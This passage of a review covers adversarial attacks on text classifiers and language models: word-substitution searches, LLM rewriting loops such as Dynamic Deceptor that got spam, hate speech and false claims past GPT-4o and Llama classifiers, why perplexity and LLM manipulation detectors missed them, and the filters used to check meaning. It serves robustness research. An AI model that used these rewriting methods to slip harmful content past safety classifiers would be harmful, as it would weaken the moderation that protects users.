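The last replacement lowers the score below one half, so the model classifies the review as positive and the search ends. "Engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived", but a reader would still call the review negative.

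The search is greedy because it never changes a replacement once it has made one. A different substitute for "contrived" might have worked better in combination with "fully", but TextFooler does not go back to test it. Even so, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries (runs of the target model) per sentence. For longer reviews, which averaged 215 words, the average was 1,134 queries.

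How much the ranking helps depends on how many words the attack may change. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random but changed the same share of them, accuracy under attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with ranking. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) also tested a random order but let the search continue through the whole text. With WordNet synonyms on long Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 53.9% of the time in random order and 54.3% when words were ranked by deletion, but random order changed more of the words (11.2% against 9.4%). With substitutes from HowNet, another database of word meanings, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time in random order and 91.9% with ranking.

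### Other greedy searches

PWWS ranks words by what their synonyms can achieve as well as by their importance. It tries every synonym for every word and records the largest fall in the correct label's probability, ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, the fall in that probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. A word's priority is

softmax(S) × ΔP,

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. An important word with no effective synonym therefore moves down the list. The drawback is that PWWS has to test all the synonyms before it makes its first change.

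Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, but it takes its candidate replacements from BERT. When BAE could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler against a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, leaving accuracy at 44.1% compared with 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's replacements may not disturb a classifier also built from BERT. When BAE could insert words as well, accuracy fell to 19.2%. The insertions can read oddly, as in "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises".

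BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them and tries replacing only the most important ones. On Yelp reviews, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.1% with an average of 273 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% with 743.

### A population of candidates

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which works on many versions of the text at once, starting with 60 that each have one word replaced. To make a replacement, the algorithm picks a word at random and finds up to eight close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, then inserts the one that most raises the target model's score for the wrong label.

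If no version flips the prediction, the algorithm creates a new generation. It draws pairs of parents, favouring versions with high scores for the wrong label. It fills each position in the child with the word from either parent at random, then replaces one more word. It also keeps the best version unchanged. It stops at the first flip or after 20 generations.

A search that keeps a population of versions can combine useful replacements from different versions, and a poor early choice affects only some of the population. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the same replacement step greedily to a single version succeeded on only 52%. In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot". This and a few similar changes moved the model from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% confidence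 in "positive".

### Ranking words with gradients

TextFooler needs a separate model run to measure the importance of each word. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted an attack cheap enough to run repeatedly during training, and built one called A2T. It ranks the words by the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L with respect to eᵢ‖₁,

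where eᵢ is the embedding of word i. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute values of the gradient's components. A large total means that the error is sensitive to that word. One pass forwards and one pass backwards through the model give the importance of every word. The model's own developer has the access to its internals that this requires.

Yoo and Qi timed attacks on a BERT classifier using 1,000 IMDB film reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds and A2T took 5,988. TextFooler took 8,760 seconds when only its ranking was replaced with a gradient-based one, so the gradients account for about three quarters of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from A2T's smaller model for checking sentence similarity. At these rates, attacking all 25,000 reviews in IMDB's training set would take about 42 hours with A2T and 120 with TextFooler.

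### What a higher success rate costs

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the substitutes and constraints the same. The table shows their results for BERT with WordNet synonyms. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Success, short reviews | Queries | Success, long reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by gradient | 53.4% | 24 | 53.7% | 94 |
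| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, every word retried at each step | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Beam search here keeps the eight best versions at each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, mixes each version with the best ones found so far. Ranked searches require work proportional to the length of the text. Beam search, and greedy search that retries every word, require work proportional to the square of the length, so the differences between methods are much larger for long reviews.

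Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS seems worse than the greedy search that retries every word, since it succeeded less often on average and used more queries in 8 of the 15 combinations. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer ones.

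The search method affected success less than the source of substitute words and the checks applied to them. On the long reviews, greedy search with words ranked by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of examples when the substitutes came from counter-fitted embeddings, 54.3% when they came from WordNet and 91.9% when they came from HowNet.

### The same constraints for both searches

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, at 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB reviews and 95.8% against 70.0% on natural language inference. But they took the genetic attack's figures from its original publication, and the attacks differed in more than their search methods. For example, the genetic attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% in an inference example, while TextFooler had no such limit.

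TextFooler also accepted less similar substitutes than the genetic attack did. Morris and colleagues, in their study of constraints, put the minimum word similarity at 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, which is still below 0.75. But TextFooler checked parts of speech and sentence similarity, which the genetic attack did not.

To separate the effects, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on 1,000 film-review sentences under identical constraints, again with BERT as the target. They first used TextFooler's own constraints, then a much stricter set that raised the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker.

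| Constraints | Greedy success | Greedy queries | Genetic success | Genetic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 77.0 | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| Strict | 10.6% | 27.1 | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

Under both sets of constraints, TextFooler's greedy search did slightly worse than the other method, which suggests that its higher published success did not come from a better search. The difference under the strict set is only 14 examples in 1,000 and could be partly chance, but the argument requires only that greedy search was not better. Tightening the constraints cut success by more than 80 percentage points for both methods. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's advantage came from looser constraints. For the inference task, the two original studies also attacked different models, which may have contributed to the advantage.

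Under the strict constraints, the genetic algorithm found 14 more flips, but if the averages cover all 1,000 sentences, it used about 4.4 million more queries, or more than 300,000 for each additional flip. A developer who needs many examples for retraining would usually do better to run the greedy search on more seed examples.

### The attacks still in use

The success rates from 2018 to 2021 are mainly of historical interest, since the targets were LSTMs, early BERT classifiers and other models of that period. But researchers still use several of the attacks as tests. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) used TextFooler and TextBugger, which also misspells words, to compare defences. They explain that the TextAttack library includes only attacks developed before 2021, and that another popular library stops at 2020.

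In Wang and Lin's tests, TextFooler still reduced the accuracy of an undefended DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, from 95.2% to 8.6% on film-review sentences. But they used the library's default settings, and TextFooler's usual constraints are the loose ones in the comparison above, so some of these flips probably come from rewordings that changed the meaning. They left out generative models such as Llama 3 because the ones they tried classified less accurately than the smaller models even without an attack.

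In 2026, Singh and colleagues used BAE and A2T as baselines for a new genetic attack, GAversary. GAversary reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. But GAversary also changed more of the words, about 21% against 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T, and in one review it turned "over the screen" into "over per screen". Unlike BAE and A2T, it does not constrain part of speech or sentence similarity, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage comes from its search and how much from its looser constraints.

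## Using language models to write new examples from a model's errors

A large language model can replace the synonym list, and it can rewrite a whole sentence instead of one word at a time. Usually, a program gives the language model a few seed examples and the tested model's response to each. The language model writes variants, the program runs the tested model on them, and a person or a second language model discards those with the wrong label. The most damaging of the remaining variants become the examples for the next round. Like a greedy word search, this procedure builds on the attempts that came closest to causing an error, but the language model isn't restricted to a list of words.

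A language model given a classifier's error may write something that is not a rewording. Suppose the classifier labels the review "The film never quite wakes up" as positive. "The film never fully comes to life" is a rewording, so the correct label is still "negative". "The jokes must have been in another film" is similar because it also complains without using an openly negative word. But it makes a different point, so someone has to decide its label.

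Three methods start from a model's errors and produce mainly new examples. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a person steers the search. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) looks for groups of validation examples where the model performs poorly. *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process.

| Method | Where the errors come from | Who assigns the labels |
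|---|---|---|
| Adaptive testing | The search itself, starting from a few test sentences | The user |
| Targeted data generation | Groups of validation examples with low accuracy | Twelve recruited people |
| LLM2LLM | Training examples that the model still gets wrong after training | The language model that writes the examples |

### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, a test is an input with an expectation about the model's output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user starts with a few tests on one topic, which the model being tested may well pass. A program puts about seven of them in a prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which writes 25 to 150 more. The program runs the tested model on the new tests and lists the worst failures first. The user reads only the first few, rejects any with a wrong expectation,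 and adds the rest to the topic for the next round.

One user worked through a series of suggested complaints, and the classifier's confidence that the sentence was positive rose with each one. It was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for one about eggs.

These examples criticise different dishes, so they are not rewordings of one another. Other failures involve sentences that are much closer to rewordings. For example, a commercial classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

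Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to find as many failures as they could in eight-minute tasks. The participants found about five times as many per minute with adaptive testing as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. Another 24 people, with no technical background, tested a filter for toxic comments. They found about ten times as many failures with adaptive testing as with a tool that only showed them the filter's output as they typed. This group always used the simpler tool first, so practice explains part of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

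To repair a model, the researchers trained it further on the accepted tests, mixed with an equal amount of its original training data. The first repair often created a new fault. For example, one sentiment model had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on those statements, it wrongly labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. A new search found this mistake, and a second round of training corrected it. On average, they needed 2.8 rounds per topic for a model that detects duplicate questions and 3.8 for a sentiment model. They stopped when the person searching judged that failures had become hard to find, and did not base this decision on a measured attack success rate.

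The repairs improved accuracy on data from other sources. After repairs to six topics, the duplicate-question model's accuracy on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with many words in common, rose from 44.4% to 53.8%. Training the model instead on CheckList's template sentences lowered its accuracy to 32.9%. The sentiment model's accuracy on DynaSent, a difficult sentiment test, rose from 62.0% to 67.0%. Both models lost about one percentage point on their ordinary validation data.

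A team at a software company was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used GPT-3 to write extra training data. That data had raised the model's F1 scores on two new datasets from 51.4 to 65.6 and from 54.4 to 66.0. About four hours of adaptive testing raised the scores to 77.3 and 76.5.

Tests written against one model can miss the faults of another. Ribeiro and Lundberg's immigration tests had exposed failures in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, but Google's classifier passed them all. One round of new suggestions then revealed that Google's classifier labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

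### Targeted data generation

Adaptive testing needs a person to choose a topic. He et al. find topics automatically by grouping validation examples for which the classifier computes similar numbers just before its final decision. This gathers many of the errors into a few groups. When they used general-purpose sentence embeddings instead, the errors were scattered at random.

In one weak group from the natural language inference data, the first sentence of each pair was about a few cases and the second was about all cases. For example, the classifier wrongly predicted that if studies in a dozen states had reached similar conclusions, then studies across the world had too.

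More data will not help every weak group. To find out which ones it might help, He and colleagues train a second model, M′, on the original training data plus part of the group. They then compare it with the original model M:

generalisation = accuracy of M′ on the rest of the group − accuracy of M on the rest of the group

interference = accuracy of M on all validation data − accuracy of M′ on all validation data

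The best candidates have high generalisation and low interference, meaning that what the model learns from some examples in the group carries over to others and the extra training does little damage to performance elsewhere.

This check ruled out one of their three tasks, detecting duplicate questions, because all the groupings had high interference. When He and colleagues read the examples, they found inconsistent labels, which writing more examples would not have fixed. For instance, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labeled duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were not.

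For the other two tasks, twelve people each had 90 minutes to work on one weak group. GPT-3 wrote similar sentences, the participants labelled them, and the program kept those whose label differed from the model's prediction. For comparison, He and colleagues ran an automatic paraphraser on the weak groups to produce the same amount of training data. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models.

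| Training data | Sentiment, weak groups | Sentiment, all | Inference, weak groups | Inference, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 93.8% | 60.6% | 93.5% |
| With GPT-3's new examples | 83.0% | 94.3% | 64.9% | 93.6% |
| With automatic paraphrases | 80.0% | 92.3% | 53.3% | 86.5% |

The overall gains amount to about two sentences out of 436 for sentiment and eight pairs out of 4,908 for inference. The gains within the weak groups are larger, but those groups are small, averaging 88 pairs for inference.

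Models trained with paraphrases of the weak examples did worse than models given no extra data, which suggests that training on rewordings of a model's errors may not fix them. The result is not a clean comparison of rewordings with new examples, though, because people had labelled GPT-3's sentences, while He and colleagues describe no such check on the paraphrases. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the correct answer.

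### LLM2LLM

Lee and colleagues use the model's errors on the training data rather than the validation data. They train a "student" model, Llama-2-7B, on a small set of seed examples and test it on those examples. For each one it still gets wrong, a "teacher" model, GPT-3.5, writes a new example that tests the same idea with different content. The teacher also writes the answer, so no person assigns labels. Lee and colleagues add the new examples to the training data, train the student again from scratch, and repeat this for ten rounds.

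| Task | Seed examples | Accuracy with seeds only | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 74 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 7,473 | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | 225 | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | 45,000 | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 20 | 52.9% | 92.7% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 40 | 82.8% | 94.0% |

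The gains are very large when there are few seed examples and mostly shrink as the number grows. Trained on 20 film reviews alone, the student was barely better than chance, so the extra data taught it the task more than it repaired particular weaknesses. All the figures are for ordinary accuracy, so they do not show whether the student became less sensitive to wording.

LLM2LLM did better than using ChatGPT to rephrase every seed, whether or not the student had got it right. With 100 arithmetic seeds, LLM2LLM reached 23.7% accuracy and rephrasing reached 18.1%. Here too the methods differ in two ways, because LLM2LLM concentrates on errors and also writes new content. Using 471 more real arithmetic problems instead gave only 19.9%, but in a task that sorts questions by type, real examples did better than generated ones (89.2% against 78.8%).

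Accuracy was higher when the teacher wrote the arithmetic examples over ten rounds (23.7%) than when it wrote them all at once (16.3%). Returning to the original seeds each round also helped. When the teacher could build on its own earlier examples, it produced 4,302 examples instead of 471, but accuracy fell to 18.3%. Lee and colleagues had noticed logical errors in some generated examples, and such errors can spread when new examples are based on earlier generated ones.

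### Rewriting a text until a classifier fails

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried to reword texts so that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B would misclassify them. Both models classified the texts from written instructions, without any training for the task. The attack needs only the model's label, not its confidence.

In the first scheme, Dynamic Deceptor, a language model explains why the target probably chose its label, turns the explanation into advice for that text, and rewrites the text accordingly. It then scores the new version's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still gives the right label, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats for up to eight rounds. The second scheme, Static Deceptor, omits the explanation and the tailored advice. With GPT-4o, Static Deceptor cost about 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for Dynamic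 Deceptor.

The tests used 100 texts of each kind, except for the second spam collection, which had 300. All the texts were harmful or false, and the attack succeeded on a text if the target then classified it as harmless or true. The table shows the success rates on texts that the target classified correctly before the attack.

| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
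|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam, second collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier method that asks a language model for standard edits, such as typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, succeeded on at most about 1% of the same texts. Feedback from the target therefore seems to help a lot, but the high success rates are greatly overstated because many of the rewrites changed the correct label. In one example, the advice was to remove the offensive language from a tweet, and the rewrite replaced an insult with "this person", so a classifier that labels the new tweet inoffensive is probably right. In another, the false claim that a congressman was responsible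 for a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he had supported it, which could be true.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some false claims gained invented details. When they tried successful rewrites on other classifiers, the rewritten tweets fooled a separate hate-speech classifier every time. They count this as evidence that the attack transfers between models, but we would also expect this result if the tweets were no longer hateful.

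Their similarity scores did not detect these changes. They rightly rejected two common automatic measures, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. Two sentences calling a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure" scored 0.96 on BERTScore and 0.82 on cosine similarity, while a successful spam rewrite scored only 0.83 and 0.29. GPT-4o gave the contradictory pair 1 out of 10, so they used a language model's score instead. But GPT-4o's rewritten tweets averaged 8.6, the highest of the four kinds of text for which they report averages. A tweet can keep its topic and most of its words while losing the insult that determined its label.

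They tested three defences, none of which involved retraining:

- Perplexity filters flag text that a language model finds improbable. With the threshold set to flag about 1% of ordinary texts, they missed between 77% and 100% of the rewrites, which are fluent.
- A language model instructed to spot manipulated inputs missed at least 92%. It also flagged up to 32% of the unaltered texts.
- Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the original label for 14–40% of the spam, but for at most 10% of the other texts.

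Sultana and colleagues attribute the poor result on hate speech to paraphrasing, which tends to soften hateful language further. In some cases, though, paraphrasing may have left no hateful content to detect. They suggest adversarial training as a remedy but did not try it.

### Whether newer versions are steadier

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613, 1106 and 0125), GPT-4 (0613, 1106, 0125 and 0409), GPT-4o (up to 1120), Llama (1 to 3) and Qwen (1.5 to 3). The GPT version numbers give the month and day of release. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall than GPT-3.5, but newer versions within a family were not consistently better than older ones. For example, with adversarially altered instructions, the three GPT-4o versions scored 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0% on one inference task, with the newest last.

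Some of the apparent setbacks have little to do with adversarial wording. GPT-3.5 version 1106 classified 18.9% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly, against 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions, largely because it often ignored the required answer format. The newest GPT-4 version scored 65.2% on another inference task with altered instructions, while the older versions scored 82.7% to 87.7%. But it scored 68.5% with the original instructions, so most of the gap was there before the attack. Scoring was also a problem for the Llama models, which could answer with only one token (a word or part of a word), although the label "not entailment" takes five.

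A more basic limitation is that Liu and colleagues, to save money, used existing collections of adversarial texts made by other researchers with different models. The results show that old attacks still work on newer models, but not how easily a new attack would succeed. Google's classifier passed a fixed adversarial test set of this kind before a new search exposed its faults.

With ordinary paraphrases, Faghih and colleagues found a clearer improvement in OpenAI's models. They compared a model's result on the original question with its most common result across the paraphrases. The table shows how often the two differed in either direction.

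| Model | Facts (SimpleQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the three except in arithmetic, where it was about as steady as GPT-4o. Meta's models showed no such trend. Llama 3.1 8B was steadier than Llama 3 8B on school arithmetic (10.6% against 13.7%) but much less steady on harder mathematics (22.0% against 12.1%). Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally steadier, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

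### How often adversarial paraphrases flip recent models

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that cause errors, which the paraphrases in that comparison were not designed to do. The model earned a reward when Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, answered its paraphrase wrongly, but no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the meaning had changed. They then tested its paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is the flip rate for one paraphrase, and the second is the share of questions that at least one of five paraphrases flipped.

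| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% / 71% | 38% / 82% | 48% / 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% / 76% | 45% / 90% | 50% / 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% / 71% | 37% / 81% | 55% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% / 51% | 46% / 61% | 42% / 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest model in any of these studies and by far the most robust here. Five attempts still flipped between one in seven and one in four of its correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was no more robust than DeepSeek-V3.

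The failures seem to be concentrated in certain questions. If each paraphrase had an independent 40% chance of flipping DeepSeek-V3's answer, 92% of its correct SimpleQuestions answers would flip on at least one of five paraphrases. The actual figure was 51%, so about half of its correct answers didn't flip on any of the five, while many of the others must have flipped on several.

These rates could be too high, because the same judge rewarded the writer during training and checked its paraphrases in the tests. The writer may have learned to produce changes in meaning that this judge misses. Some answers might also have changed without any rewording. Cho and colleagues found a 10% failure rate when they sent older models the same input twice, about the same as GPT-5's rate for a single paraphrase. The rates could also be too low, because the writer was trained only against Qwen2.5-3B, and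 a writer trained on GPT-5's mistakes would probably find more of them.

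## Filtering candidates for meaning and coherence

An attack searches for any rewording that flips the model's prediction, and changing the meaning is often the easiest way to flip it. The usefulness of the results therefore depends largely on the filters. Developers usually apply the fastest filters first and run the slower ones only on the candidates that remain.

Two bad rewordings show what each filter catches. Morris and colleagues report in their study of constraints that TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". PWWS could change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it".

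### Word similarity

The first filter compares the embedding u of the old word with the embedding v of the new one. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the embeddings u and v both have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so a minimum cosine similarity is equivalent to a maximum distance. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the maximum distance from 1 to about 0.45.

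The score ignores the rest of the sentence, so it can't depend on which sense of a word the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee measured how much this matters, using news texts that TextFooler had attacked. For each word TextFooler had changed, they collected WordNet synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in other senses, antonyms, other forms of the same word, and random words. They calculated how well the similarity score separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other groups. In the table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

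| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Separation |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at removing opposites and unrelated words, but it often lets through a swap like "urge". The last figure is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to score higher than its true synonyms. For example, "recommends" is likely to score higher than "commend" as a substitute for "recommend".

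When swaps aren't filtered, as in PWWS, most use the wrong sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps from 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier and found that 20.2% used the right sense and 75.4% used another, though a breakdown in their appendix gives 16.2% for the right sense. A program identified the sense used in each sentence, so its mistakes affect these figures. A swap in the wrong sense also doesn't always make the label wrong. For example, "I highly urge it" is odd English but still a favourable review.

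Taking candidates from embeddings or from BERT does not solve the problem. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the sense used in the text and 1.01 for the word's other senses. For BERT's top 30 suggestions for a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. WordNet lists no relation between most of the remaining candidates and the original word. The neighbours of "private", for example, include "personal" and "confidential" but also "camera" and "soldier". Nobody rated the candidates with no listed relation, and some are probably usable.

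### Sentence similarity

A sentence encoder turns each sentence into one embedding, and the filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between the original and the rewording. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder with a minimum of 0.878, and BAE uses the same encoder with 0.936. Both compare only a 15-word window around the latest change. BAE compares each version with the previous one instead of the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one without any step failing the test.

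Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text, using one kind of substitute at a time, and measured how similar the result was to the original. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their minimum score at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad substitutions overlapped so much that no single cut-off could separate them.

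The choice of encoder makes some difference. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at telling antonyms from synonyms, but two stronger general-purpose ones showed much the same weakness as Google's. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that using an antonym instead of a synonym widened the angle between embeddings by about 50% for SimCSE but only about 15% for OpenELM. Chiang and Lee attribute the weakness to training, arguing that most encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which is what a word-swapping attack produces.

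### Parts of speech and grammar

A part-of-speech filter requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. "Recommend" and "urge" are both verbs, so that swap passes. TextFooler's version of the filter also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. "Grates" probably got through because the part-of-speech tagger labeled "grating" as a noun or a verb.

Grammar checkers check the whole sentence. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 examples from the two attacks, cases of this error rose from 20 in the original text to 294 in the altered text. LanguageTool probably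 has no rule against unnatural phrases like "I highly urge it".

LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms, though. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and made an average of 4.37 verbs per text ungrammatical. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It missed the errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers" and in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", which began a sentence whose next verb was "sets".

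### Fluency

A language model can estimate how probable each word is, given the words before it. Perplexity summarises these estimates for a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(word | earlier words))

A perplexity of 100 means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions put to models that had to answer from a supplied document. In one test against Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, questions from an attack that swaps single tokens had a perplexity of 13,379, compared with 278 for paraphrases written by a language model.

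Perplexity also varies with the subject. Paraphrases from the same attack, aimed at Llama 3.1 8B, had a perplexity of 22.8 on one set of questions and 88.5 on another. Comparing each rewording with its own original therefore makes more sense than applying one limit to everything. "A grates, lanky flick" would almost certainly have a higher perplexity than its original, and "I highly urge it" probably would too, since "highly" often comes before "recommend".

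Fluency has little to do with meaning, however. "The food was bad" is as fluent as "The food was good". Perplexity filters measure fluency, so they missed most of Sultana and colleagues' rewrites.

### Entailment and language-model judges

An entailment model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Checking one direction is not enough, because "The film won an Oscar" entails "The film won an award" but not the reverse. Sharma and colleagues therefore require both, with q for the original question and q′ for the reworded one:

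Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

They use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to make both decisions. Running it on thousands of candidates would take too long, so their word-swapping attacks use sentence similarity during the search and call the model only at the end. To save money, *SECA* (2025) calls its checker only for candidates that beat the best attack found so far.

Two people checked 150 of Sharma and colleagues' examples. Their agreement with the judge on equivalence, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 and 0.64. Their agreement on whether the answer was faithful to the document was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86, so equivalence seems harder to judge. After this filter, one attack still made between 24% and 70% of GPT-5-mini's originally faithful answers unfaithful, depending on the dataset.

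*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) was an early attempt to have language models rate adversarially reworded news titles for fluency and preserved meaning. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested newer judges in more detail. Each edit was meant to change one attribute of a text but not another, such as the opinion of a restaurant's food but not its service. An edit passed only if two language models both accepted it.

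For the restaurant reviews, Klein compared the verdicts on 529 pairs with labels from crowd workers. Of the accepted edits, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all edits. But the judges rejected half of the correct edits, partly for faults in fluency or meaning that the workers' labels did not cover.

Klein then planted errors in edits that both judges had accepted. The table shows how often the judges accepted the damaged versions of one set of product reviews, with 50 edits in each row.

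| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B accepts | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judged a second time) | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges caught nearly all the reversed opinions, which is what the developer of a sentiment classifier most needs. They let most small factual changes through, as Klein's rule allows, but such changes would ruin examples for a fact-checking system. Using two judges helped most with changes in the strength of an opinion, because gpt-oss-120b alone missed most of them. However, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 read a sample of the edits that passed and rated 12% to 22% of those that added or removed a negation as wrong. A typical error was replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary".

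Asking for a score instead of a yes or no means choosing a threshold again. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in extracts from Wikipedia and asked seven language models to rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol). For extracts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, a minimum score of 90 would accept 99% of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, but only 16% with GPT-4o.

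The prompt also affects the scores. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands, Gemma's average score for extracts with a negation rose from 81 to 91. A developer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each combination of judge, prompt and text length. Comparing only the sentences that changed would at least remove the effect of length.

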